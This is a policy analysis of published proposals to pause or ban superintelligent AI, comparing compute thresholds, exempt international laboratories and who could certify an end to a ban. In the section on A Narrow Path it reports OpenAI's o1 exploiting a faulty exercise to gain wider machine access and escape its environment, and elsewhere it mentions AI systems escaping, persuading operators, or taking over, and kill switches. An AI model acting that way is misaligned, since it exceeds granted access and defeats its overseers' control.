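# Who could end an AI ban: certifying bodies and exit procedures in published pause and prohibition proposals

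## What the proposals would ban, and the different ways a ban can end

Since 2023, researchers, campaign groups and legislators have published proposals that would stop companies and governments from developing the most powerful general AI systems. Many of them describe the stop as temporary. One is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It defines a "Halt" as a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, that would last until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. A definition like this leaves open who would decide that the confidence is justified and who could then lift the moratorium. The proposals differ considerably in how fully they answer these two questions.

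Most of these bans aim at artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI at about the human level across those tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, uses the broad definition of ASI in its introduction and a narrower one in its articles. In the articles, ASI is any AI with enough superhuman ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Both definitions describe what a finished system could do, so they are not much help to an inspector who has to decide whether to stop a project before the system exists. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but that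 nobody can confidently predict those capabilities beforehand. Their draft, like most of the others, therefore limits the amount of computation used in training, which can be measured.

### Compute thresholds

Developers train a modern AI model by using specialised chips to run very large numbers of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which gradually adjust the numerical settings that determine the model's behaviour. A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a reporting duty, an approval requirement or a ban applies. The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. By their calculation, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Frontier developers use thousands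 of chips. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the draft's limit.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published from 2023 onwards and found that most rely on such thresholds. One reason is that more training compute has tended to produce more capable models, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, so a compute figure can serve as a first filter for the models most likely to be dangerous. It matters at least as much that inspectors can find and count chips. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, that one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make them, and that data centres are visible from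 satellites. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, add that cloud-computing providers already track the size of training runs for ordinary business purposes.

The proxy becomes less reliable as algorithms improve, because a fixed limit on computation then allows more capable systems. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. If that rate held for four years, a developer who stayed just under a limit of 10^24 FLOP could then build what takes about 8 × 10^25 FLOP today, since 3^4 is 81. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time for this reason, and Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms.

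The proposals also set different compute thresholds. In those reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, international regulation would begin at between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* uses a limit of 10^27 FLOP in its worked example, a million times the lowest of those thresholds.

### The texts and their legal status

As of early December 2026, none of the proposed treaties is in force. In September, world leaders at the United Nations called for slowing the race to superintelligence. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions. A day earlier, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) was still urging governments to act.

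Three of the texts are draft treaties, all privately written and not legally binding. The oldest is Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which would set up a global moratorium on dangerous AI development. MIRI produced the other two. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in September 2025 as a companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its authors state that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. The draft by Scher and colleagues followed in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of it describes it as an example of an agreement.

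The policy plans are looser in form:

- The MAGIC plan of October 2023, by Hausenloy and colleagues, would forbid advanced AI development everywhere except in one international laboratory.
- *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, comes from ControlAI, the campaigning nonprofit that Miotti founded. It has three phases, and the first aims to prevent anyone from developing ASI for 20 years.
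- The Conditional AI Safety Treaty of March 2025 has "treaty" in its name, but Scholefield and colleagues present it as a list of recommended provisions at the end of their review. It would halt individual models that AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced AI, judge too risky.
- *Keep the Future Human* sketches a pause that the United States would begin and then urge on other countries.
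- Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a plan from six authors, two of whom had worked on the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. They want to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so".

The best-known public statement is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 22 October 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). Tens of thousands of people have signed the statement, which has no legal effect.

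Unlike other proposals, a bill can become law through an existing legislative procedure. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on US and UK bills that seek a ban. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026), published later the same month, describes a US bill, which Congress has not passed, that would permanently ban ASI and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

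Several of these texts share authors. Miotti is an author of the 2023 draft treaty, the MAGIC plan and *A Narrow Path*, and Scher is an author of both MIRI's research agenda and its second draft treaty. Agreement among the proposals is therefore weaker evidence of independent judgement than it would be if each had different authors.

### How a restriction can end

The most direct way to end a ban is to change the text that contains it. The parties to a treaty can amend it, and a legislature can repeal a statute. A later Congress could repeal even a permanent ban on ASI, such as the one proposed by the bill in Barrett's report.

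Raising a compute threshold relaxes the restriction without changing the wording of the ban. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, Article I forbids every party to develop ASI. Article IV forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP and lets the treaty's technical body change that limit by a procedure separate from the one for amendments. If the limit rose to 10^25, a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the size of DeepSeek-V3's, would become permissible, subject to approval and monitoring, with no change to Article I. Article II presumes that any unauthorised project over the limits aims at ASI, and that presumption would no longer apply to a run of this size.

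A party that objected to raising a threshold could still cite Article I's wider duty not to permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI". But the draft defines dangerous activities through its later articles, including the thresholds, and allows the technical body's work to modify that definition. Enough increases could leave the ban on ASI in the text but with no practical limit, without a vote on ending it.

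A carve-out lets a named activity exceed a limit that still applies to everything else. Both MIRI drafts mention self-driving vehicles and medical technology as candidates. The MAGIC plan's exemption for its single laboratory is much wider, because it covers an institution rather than an activity. If the laboratory's work went well, Hausenloy and colleagues would let it move from narrow scientific tools to powerful general-purpose systems, which the moratorium would still ban for everyone else.

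When approval covers a single system, nobody has to declare that the danger in general has passed. Under the plan of Scholefield and colleagues, a developer above the threshold may continue if the safety institutes are convinced that the model poses no unacceptable risk.

A restriction can also expire on a date fixed in advance, regardless of what is known about safety by then. Neither MIRI draft contains such a date, and both provide for unlimited duration. *A Narrow Path* sets a target of 20 years for how long its measures should hold, but that target does not make them expire.

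A ban can end through withdrawal or collapse without any certifying body. Both MIRI drafts let a state leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, though it must first give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Unlimited duration offers little protection against either outcome. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* notes that the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance.

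A pause by one country would be even more fragile. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. In the example in *Keep the Future Human*, the United States would tell other countries from the start that it may lift its pause if they do not take similar steps. Scher and colleagues also concede that leaders inside a working treaty might one day weigh the risk of a rival's covert project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building ASI themselves. A ban that ended this way would end without any finding that ASI had become safe.

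### Seven questions about an exit procedure

An exit procedure consists of the steps by which a restriction relaxes or ends under a proposal's own rules. The certifying body is the organ that formally finds that the conditions for doing so hold. Seven questions separate one procedure from another:

1. Who may propose that the restriction end?
2. Who assesses the evidence?
3. Who decides?
4. By what decision rule does that body act, such as a majority, two thirds or consensus (adoption only if no member objects)?
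5. What is the exit condition, the state of the world that must hold first?
6. What is the default outcome if the deciding body takes no decision?
7. Can anyone reimpose the restriction afterwards?

Who assesses the evidence and who makes the decision need separate questions, because a body of scientists may judge the evidence while governments keep the vote. What happens if nobody acts can vary even within one treaty. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty*, the general ban continues, but a request to carry out a medium-sized training run succeeds if the treaty's agency does not respond within 30 days, unless the agency gives notice that it needs longer. Restoring a limit after it has been lifted does not recall what developers released in the meantime. For models that predate their treaty, Scher and colleagues accept that it is not feasible to prevent people from using a model once developers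 have published its weights, the numerical settings that training produced.

Answers to these questions fall into three grades. The best is a written rule that lets a reader work out what would have to happen. The November 2025 draft has one for amendments, which take effect when its Executive Council reaches consensus. The middle grade is a named body without a rule. Scholefield and colleagues, for instance, leave the judgement of unacceptable risk to the safety institutes but give no voting rule if the institutes disagree. The lowest grade is no answer. A text can get different grades on different questions. The Statement on Superintelligence, for example, sets two exit conditions but doesn't say who would judge whether either is met.

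A draft treaty's grade depends on its articles, not the accompanying commentary. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting their restrictions, including a years-long record of success in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. The list is in the explanatory report, so signing the treaty would not commit a government to any of it.

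## One authorised laboratory that decides when to go further: the Multinational AGI Consortium

Hausenloy and colleagues would exempt one laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), from their proposed global moratorium. MAGIC could move on to more powerful systems while the ban stayed in force for everyone else. Any account of how the ban ends therefore has to cover both permission for MAGIC to go further and permission for the rest of the world to resume.

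### The monopoly and its limit

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest limiting training runs to 10^24 FLOP, which they judged appropriate given how much computation frontier models used in 2023. Member countries would require cloud-computing companies to block larger runs on their territory, and would check one another's enforcement. They would also restrict exports of advanced chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

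*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, lists four later proposals with strict training limits, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. MAGIC's limit is at the bottom of that range. A lower limit makes the laboratory's exemption matter more, because there would be a wider range of systems that only the laboratory could train.

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that an advanced system may improve rapidly during training, so an audit of the finished model could come too late. They conclude that training must take place in one centralised facility, where someone can watch it continuously and abort it if necessary. This argument supports close supervision, but it doesn't show that anyone should train such systems, since a ban without exceptions would also prevent an accident during training. Unlike such a ban, the laboratory would allow research into safer systems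 and offer scientific and economic benefits that give countries a reason to join.

### The sequence inside the laboratory

The plan for the laboratory's own work has a clear order:

1. Researchers experiment with the largest current models. The authors' example is GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.
2. Instead of scaling up to a bigger model, they improve safer designs, making them easier to interpret and limiting what they can do.
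3. They try to build systems that match existing capabilities and are "provably safe".
4. If they succeed, they slowly make the systems more capable.
5. If they cannot prove safety, they stop building and wait for new evidence and breakthroughs.

The last step is the strictest rule in the plan. Work in the laboratory stops by default when proof is missing, without anyone having to vote for a stop. The rule for restarting is much looser, because Hausenloy and colleagues don't say how much new evidence would be needed or who would decide when there was enough.

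The starting point also depends on when the laboratory is founded. A laboratory founded in late 2026 would begin with models far more capable than GPT-4 if it followed the words "largest current models" rather than the GPT-4 example.

The plan does not define "provably safe", and the authors concede that they lack substantial empirical evidence for safer designs. They mention two candidates. Cognitive emulation would imitate human-like reasoning so that a system's limits are predictable, and the open agency model would separate a system's picture of the world from its planning and acting. Testing alone could not have supplied the proof when Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025. They quote a 2024 statement by the UK's AI Security Institute that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. If read strictly, the third step could therefore hold the laboratory at existing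 capabilities for many years.

The MAGIC paper later describes the sequence a second time, in terms of what the laboratory would produce. The laboratory would begin with narrow systems for particular scientific tasks, such as curing cancer or extending AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Its results would have to be checked for safety risks before release. After that, "if MAGIC's systems are deemed to be sufficiently safe", research could move on to powerful general-purpose systems.

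These two accounts are hard to reconcile. GPT-4 is already a general-purpose model, so the first account starts with the kind of system the second puts last. Perhaps the laboratory would study general models from the start and release only narrow products at first, but the authors don't say so.

The standard of evidence also loosens, from a proof of safety to a judgement that a system is "sufficiently" safe, at the step to powerful general-purpose systems, where a mistake would do the most harm. A proof either works or fails, at least in principle, but whether a system is sufficiently safe depends on how much risk the judge will accept.

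### Who would do the deeming

Hausenloy and colleagues never say who at the laboratory would decide when to go further. Their plan has no council, assembly or director, no voting rule, and no way for a member country to appeal. They acknowledge that they do not address the specific rules needed to enforce the ban, but they also leave out rules for the laboratory's own decisions.

The second half of the paper covers membership. An international treaty would create the laboratory, perhaps championed by the United States and China, and the founders would commit early to letting every other country take part. Members would share the benefits through a mechanism that the paper leaves for later. States that would otherwise be bystanders could "meaningfully influence the direction of AI development", but the plan does not describe how.

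The most specific rule about people concerns hiring. In choosing researchers, the laboratory would consider four things:

- the necessary level of expertise
- conflicts of interest
- security checks
- international representation, as far as possible

These are sensible criteria for choosing staff, and the second and fourth might make the staff's judgements more trustworthy. But the proposal does not specify that researchers who meet all four would have a vote on whether the laboratory should proceed.

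In practice the laboratory would probably make the judgement, because hardly anyone else would see the evidence. Under the plan, its scientists would work in separate compartments and sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison. Research would be thoroughly vetted before the laboratory shared it, even with researchers from member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues expect states to join even without access to the internal research. A council of governments added to this plan would have to rely on the laboratory's own account of its safety, unless the council also had inspectors with full clearance.

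The proposal also allows for a looser arrangement of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. More independent teams could catch more errors, but they could also disagree about whether a design was safe, and the plan has no rule for settling such disagreements.

Miotti and Wasil (2023) come closer to naming who would decide. Their paper *Taking control*, written for the UK's upcoming AI Safety Summit, also proposes MAGIC. Under their proposal, the laboratory could develop powerful systems once "MAGIC researchers and world leaders" have compelling evidence that they can do so safely. Another passage gives the decision to "world leaders and AI experts", who must find the work both safe and beneficial for humanity. This adds political approval, which the MAGIC paper lacks, but it is still some way from a procedure, because Miotti and Wasil don't specify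 which leaders count, whether all of them must agree, or what happens if the scientists are convinced and the leaders are not.

Miotti and Wasil are more concrete about the evidence they would require from companies, which could still develop models of intermediate size. A company might have to show that its system cannot autonomously deceive people, or that getting round its safeguards would cost more than a set sum (they suggest $100,000). Their model is nuclear licensing, in which a regulator sets a numerical limit on risk and the operator must show that it stays below that limit. They admit that AI experts do not know how to demonstrate safety in this way. They don't say that MAGIC would have to pass the same tests before building a larger model.

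Miotti and Wasil would give world leaders one means of intervening in an emergency, a "kill switch", which is a tested system for halting AI development or withdrawing a model from use. MAGIC would maintain this system, so if the emergency began inside MAGIC, the leaders would depend on the institution they were trying to stop.

### When everyone else could start again

The MAGIC paper sets out no end to the moratorium for outsiders. Hausenloy and colleagues discuss lowering the limit but not raising it. If the laboratory built safe general-purpose systems, member states could deploy them and share the profits, but a company that trained its own would still be breaking the law. *We can prevent AI disaster*, an essay in favour of MAGIC, describes the same monopoly. Hausenloy and colleagues write that MAGIC could lay the groundwork for long-term regulation, which may hint that others could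 eventually be allowed to train such systems, but they describe no step towards this, so the monopoly would continue indefinitely unless someone acted to end it.

A lasting monopoly has costs that a temporary one might avoid. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, an analysis from the research organisation Forethought, compares an international project with regulated private development. It lists concentration of power, abuse of power and reduced innovation among the possible results of centralisation. Its author still tentatively favours an international project as the best feasible option.

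*Taking control* would have MAGIC set and update the threshold above which only the consortium may work. MAGIC would also set the acceptable level of risk for companies below that threshold and certify the national regulators who review them. The signatory states would meet at least once a year to discuss possible changes, but the paper doesn't mention a vote for them, so MAGIC could raise the threshold, or refuse to, without their consent.

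MAGIC would decide both whether its own work may go further and whether others may compete with it. It would attract researchers by offering work they could do nowhere else, which gives its staff a reason to be generous when judging their own next project and strict when judging potential competitors. Giving the second decision to a separate body would remove part of this conflict of interest, though that body would face the same problem of access to secret evidence.

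Miotti and Wasil also confuse the effects of high and low thresholds. They write that a threshold set too low would let someone develop AGI outside MAGIC, and that one set too high would delay safe work. The reverse is true, since a higher threshold allows larger training runs. This is presumably a slip, but the same mistake in a treaty could loosen the ban.

### The objection to exempting anyone

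Critics of the exemption argue that it contradicts the reason for having a ban. If nobody knows how to build AGI safely, an uncontrollable system is as dangerous in an international laboratory as in a company or an army, however good its owner's intentions.

The objection can be put as a dilemma about where to set the limit. If the limit is so low that exceeding it is certainly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects and will see little reason to leave that to MAGIC. If the limit is high enough that exceeding it is dangerous, it is dangerous for MAGIC too. The critics also argue that people can accept a rule that nobody may build something, but that a rule reserving it for a supposedly more responsible group invites suspicion.

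Defenders can answer with security, caution and the absence of a race.

Security is the weakest of these answers. Hausenloy and colleagues describe a site cut off from the internet, with biometric locks, patrols and strict background checks. Most of these measures protect the system from thieves and careless staff. Disconnection would also make it harder for a system to escape, but it would help little if the system persuaded its operators to act for it, or if members mistakenly judged it safe and deployed it widely.

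Caution is a better answer to the dilemma, because a compute threshold is only a proxy for danger. Two systems trained with the same computation could carry very different risks if one has a safer design. A laboratory that kept to the five-step sequence would begin at existing capabilities and go further only with proof, so it might cross the limit more safely than a company scaling up an ordinary model. This depends on safer designs being possible and, without a named judge, on trusting someone to enforce the stop rule.

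Miotti and Wasil argue that the global cap would let MAGIC do its research without pressure from competitors to move quickly, and Forethought agrees that a monopoly could leave more time to manage alignment failures. But Forethought also warns that bureaucracy might make an international project fall behind its competitors, incompetence might lead to an AI takeover, and involving more countries might make secrets harder to keep.

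The benefit also lasts only as long as the moratorium holds. To show that a project can keep secrets, Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak. But a country could hide a rival AI project by the same means. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a 2026 proposal for tighter international control, notes that the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and secretly ran a weapons network of around 40,000 people. Western intelligence badly underestimated the network's size until defectors revealed it. If MAGIC's directors suspected a hidden competitor, they would again feel pressure to hurry.

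Much of the dispute is about whether researchers can learn to control advanced AI using systems below the limit. If they can, the exemption adds danger for little gain. But if some of the necessary experiments need larger systems, a ban without exceptions could prevent anyone from gathering the evidence that would justify lifting it. Hausenloy and colleagues do not show that larger systems are necessary, and their plan begins with models at existing capability levels.

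### A treaty without the exemption

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft also by Miotti and Wasil, seems to meet the objection. Critics have noted that it does not mention MAGIC, and its list of obligations exempts no laboratory. Article II requires states to prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. Another paragraph bans human-level AI and ASI regardless of how much computation they use.

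Article VI revives part of the idea by committing the parties to negotiate in good faith to create an international agency, which would verify compliance and also research "highly powerful artificial intelligence systems" to find out how to control them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* already included the clause when its drafters posted it for comment. It is unclear whether the agency could train models above the cap. Article II makes no exception for it, and any laboratory it ran would presumably be on some state's territory. When negotiating the agency's powers, the parties might exempt it from the cap or confine it to smaller systems.

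The same article contains the treaty's exit clause. The agency would adjust the thresholds, and the moratorium threshold "may be lifted" if the agency acquires compelling evidence that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and ASI. That evidence would concern the skill of one specialised agency, but lifting the threshold would free everyone from the moratorium, including developers with less skill and less caution.

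The clause applies only to the compute threshold, so the separate prohibition on human-level AI and ASI would remain. The draft has no article on amendments, so the parties would need to agree on a way to remove that prohibition. The preamble sets a broader condition for creating such systems: the international community must be confident that it can control them, and the necessary governance must be in place. It doesn't specify how the community would express that confidence.

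Until the agency exists, the only forum would be a yearly conference in Geneva, where the parties would review the moratorium threshold. The draft gives the conference no voting rule and sets no deadline for creating the agency. The draft could enter into force with only two ratifications, so the first conference might consist of two states. If they disagreed, the threshold would presumably stay at 10^24 FLOP. A dissatisfied state could leave on six months' notice, half the period in the two MIRI drafts.

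### Joint laboratories with a ceiling

The Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, a proposal by Tolga Bilge, was one of the models for the compute cap treaty. As Scholefield and colleagues described it in 2025, it does include a joint laboratory, the Joint AI Safety Laboratory (JAISL), which would research alignment and have the exclusive right to develop models above 10^23 FLOP. Unlike MAGIC, JAISL would have a ceiling of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above which the treaty would unconditionally forbid all development. DeepSeek-V3's training run would fall between the two limits.

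Scholefield and colleagues also describe a framework convention proposed by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, which sets its thresholds by risk rather than computation. A joint laboratory would take over above a "tolerable" level of risk, and a ban would apply above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control mechanisms became available. Scholefield and colleagues don't identify who would certify that this exit condition had been met.

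| Proposal | Open to other developers | Reserved for the laboratory | Closed to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC plan | Up to 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP | Nothing |
| Compute cap treaty | Up to 10^24 FLOP, with safeguards from 10^21 | Nothing stated | Above 10^24 FLOP |
| Treaty on AI Safety and Cooperation | Up to 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Framework convention | Up to "tolerable" risk | From "tolerable" to "unacceptable" risk | Above "unacceptable" risk |

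A ceiling limits the damage a mistaken judgement inside the laboratory can do, and it stops the laboratory from deciding on its own to exceed that limit. It does not fully answer the critics, since a system below the ceiling might still be dangerous, especially as algorithms improve. Someone would also have to raise the ceiling, and Scholefield and colleagues report no procedure for doing so. The treaty would create an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission, but their review gives no voting rule for it.

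*Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter, calls for a similar combination: compute thresholds, a joint safety laboratory and a commission to monitor compliance. It calls for a procedure to lower the thresholds but does not mention one for raising them. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* also includes a joint laboratory, called GUARD.

### Letting a minority of states stop the laboratory

*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, the 2026 proposal that recalls the Soviet weapons programme, has the most developed voting rules of any plan in this family. It would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) to gather most of the world's frontier computing power into a few secure sites and supervise AI development there. The threshold for compulsory supervision would fall as algorithms improved.

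The consortium's executive would be modelled on that of the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six Western European countries placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority in the 1950s. Member states would appoint its leaders for fixed terms, and a parliament could dismiss them. The executive could act quickly and call a pause if the organisation failed to make its systems safe. A "sufficiently large minority" of member states could also impose a pause against the executive's wishes.

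The author suggests letting around 30 per cent of members trigger remote off-switches on the computing sites, though the threshold might need to be higher, possibly above half. The aim is to prevent a coalition from shielding a dangerous project, while also preventing one country or a handful from using the switch on their own. Penalties would escalate. A fairly small share of members could cut a violator's access to the most advanced models, and a larger share would have to agree before the organisation reduced its access to computing power in general. As a last resort, a state could attack the sites by itself, so the organisation would place them far from population centres.

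These rules would fill a large gap in the MAGIC plan by letting states outside the laboratory's management stop its work. They include no rule for ending a pause, however, and the choice of rule would determine how much power the minority has. In an organisation with 100 members, for example, 30 might be able to impose a pause. If the pause lasts as long as 30 members support it, at least 71 must want to resume before work can start again. If a simple majority can end it, 51 members could cancel it the next day.

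Other developers would regain only part of their freedom. As the situation stabilised, states would regain control of more computing power, but they would use it to run models the IOCCR had developed, for purposes it had approved and could monitor. The proposal doesn't specify who would decide that the situation was stable, and it sets no point at which states or companies could again train frontier models without IOCCR supervision.

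## ControlAI's A Narrow Path: a commission, a laboratory and a 20-year horizon

ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, also has an exempt laboratory, but a separate international commission would inspect compliance with the ban. Miotti wrote *A Narrow Path* with three co-authors, a year after co-writing the MAGIC plan. In its successive phases, countries would stop the most dangerous work, make that halt last, and then concentrate on more powerful AI that people can control. The goal is "transformative AI under human control", which Miotti describes as a tool that could automate large amounts of work and speed up science. He distinguishes it from superintelligence, so the plan could fully succeed while the ban on superintelligence stayed in force.

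### Three phases

The phases are numbered from zero:

- Phase 0 (safety): countries immediately adopt laws and create institutions strong enough to prevent anyone from developing ASI for 20 years.
- Phase 1 (stability): international institutions keep those measures from collapsing because of rivalry between states or secret projects.
- Phase 2 (flourishing): researchers work out the science and engineering needed for transformative AI.

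Miotti explained the phases at length in a 2024 Future of Life Institute podcast, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. The safety phase combines a licensing system for large models with three prohibitions that apply regardless of how much computation a system uses.

One prohibition covers AIs that improve other AIs, because such systems could advance faster than people can follow and so make every other limit ineffective. It applies only to "found systems", ControlAI's term for programs produced by mathematical optimisation, such as large language models, rather than written by hand. A developer could use AI to transcribe a meeting about GPT-5 but could not have GPT-4 contribute considerably to building it.

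Another covers AIs that can break out of their environment. Miotti's example is a security exercise that OpenAI set for its o1 model in 2024. The exercise was faulty, so the model gained wider access to the machine it was running on, started a new environment and solved the problem there.

The last covers "unbounded" AIs, whose capabilities their developers cannot predict. A program that reads cancer scans is easy to bound. A general-purpose model could also count as bounded if its developer showed that it lacked a particular dangerous capability, perhaps because its training data contained no chemistry and it had not learned chemistry indirectly.

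These three prohibitions complicate any exit because they would remain in place even if the compute threshold were raised. A developer could satisfy the rule on unbounded systems without a vote by demonstrating a system's limits, which national regulators would check before deployment. In the licensing system, a model that outperformed human remote workers would count as having crossed a compute threshold, even if it was trained with less compute. Miotti presents this as a safeguard against better algorithms, but it also means that raising the compute limit would not automatically permit such a model.

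ControlAI would also cap the total computing power of each data centre, so that anyone who broke the rules would still need years to train a much larger model. If the cap were 10^17 FLOP per second, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take a little over three years, and one of 10^26 FLOP would take more than 30. Raising the limit on training runs from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would therefore be of little use to a developer with one such data centre unless the cap rose too.

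The plan defines the move from one phase to the next less clearly. Governments can verify that they have passed the safety phase's laws, but they cannot know in the first few years whether those laws will hold for 20 years, so a decision that the phase had succeeded would have to rest on a forecast. Miotti speaks of turning to international stability "if we do succeed" in building defences, and to flourishing once the world is safe and the international system is stable. Neither he nor the plan's published summary names a body that would declare either condition met.

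The phases also overlap. The safety phase already relies on an international treaty, and Miotti wants governments to immediately start the measurement research that belongs to the flourishing phase. So the sequence is probably best read as an order of priorities.

### What the 20 years mean

ControlAI uses 20 years as a standard for judging its own measures. According to the summary of *A Narrow Path*, those measures should prevent superintelligence for 20 years "with correct execution", and the plan as a whole aims for a response that solves the problem for "at least" that long. Some readers have described the safety phase as a 20-year moratorium, which wrongly suggests that the ban would end after a fixed term.

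Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that the 20-year figure was a "forcing function". He said that policy proposals are often too vague to test, and that people who commit to a number have to ask whether they really expect the whole set of measures to work for that long. He compared this to checking a mathematical proof. He chose 20 years because governments are slow, international agreements are complicated and people tend to underestimate how long large projects take. He knew people who thought 20 years was too short and expected others to think it too long.

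The 20-year target is demanding because *A Narrow Path* estimates that superintelligence could arrive within 3 to 15 years. The measures would therefore have to hold for 5 to 17 years after companies could otherwise have built it, while the hardware and algorithms available to a would-be violator kept improving.

The 20 years are a target, not a minimum term. Miotti thought that with enough effort governments could set up the institutions, agree on global rules and lay the scientific foundations for safe transformative AI in less time. The target gives no reason to keep waiting if researchers finish early, and it does not permit anyone to proceed at year 20 if the work is unfinished. He agreed with his interviewer that, in principle, the world should hold off on superintelligence for as long as it takes to understand and align such systems.

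The starting date is also unclear. The 20 years end in 2044 if counted from the plan's publication, but a country that adopted the measures in 2027 might count to 2047. The difference hardly matters for a planning target, but if governments came to treat the number as a promise, a state that wanted to leave could argue that the agreed period was over.

In Miotti's view, waiting would mean giving up less than the word "moratorium" implies. He stressed that ControlAI opposes the development of superintelligence specifically, and he expected other AI to transform work and education within five to ten years. If he is right, governments would already be getting large benefits from permitted systems and might feel less pressure to end the ban early. Those benefits could also increase the pressure by persuading people that the banned systems would bring even more.

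### An inspectorate and a laboratory

The stability phase would create an International AI Safety Commission, which Miotti likens to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. The commission would track stocks of computing power, monitor whether countries enforced the safety conditions, and make sure each country had its own licensing system. Countries would also monitor one another.

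The IAEA is a clearer model for the commission's inspections than for the power to relax a limit. The IAEA checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, while national authorities license the reactors. A commission on the same model could report that every country was complying with a compute threshold but have no authority to change it. Miotti did not tell the Future of Life Institute how states would appoint the commission's members, how they would vote, or who would set the threshold.

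The other institution is the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). Miotti compares it to CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European countries run jointly. GUARD would work under security rules as strict as those for national secrets and could do more advanced research than private companies. Member countries would share the benefits of systems that GUARD had proved safe.

Miotti sees GUARD partly as a way to keep countries in the treaty. A country that accepts limits on its own companies may fear that others are secretly continuing, and a shared laboratory gives it a stake in the most advanced permitted work. GUARD would also include a "credible commitment" to share the gains, so that no single country could keep them all. Critics of exempt laboratories would object to GUARD for the same reasons as to MAGIC, although the separate commission could fix one of MAGIC's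 weaknesses, its lack of outside inspectors.

To see how much difference the commission would make, suppose that GUARD's researchers want to train a system above the limit for companies.

GUARD's managers would presumably make the request, if one were needed. Miotti said the laboratory's security rules would "enable" more advanced research than companies are allowed to do. This could mean that GUARD has standing permission for anything short of superintelligence, or that it qualifies to apply for permission one run at a time.

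The commission is the obvious body to check the request. Its inspectors could ask whether the planned system was bounded, whether it might break out and whether other AIs had helped to design it. But Miotti describes the commission as monitoring countries, and GUARD would be an international organisation, so the treaty would have to place it under the commission's supervision. Once somebody has granted approval, technology could help enforce it. Miotti hopes for chips that can verify whether a training run is authorised, whether the developer's licence is still valid and how much computation the run is using.

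Miotti's account does not identify who would approve GUARD's runs. If GUARD approved its own, it would have the same conflict of interest as MAGIC, and inspectors could only watch. If the commission approved them, its staff would later have to inspect work they had authorised, and might be reluctant to report their own mistakes. If the member states decided, they would be voting on a project whose benefits they expected to share.

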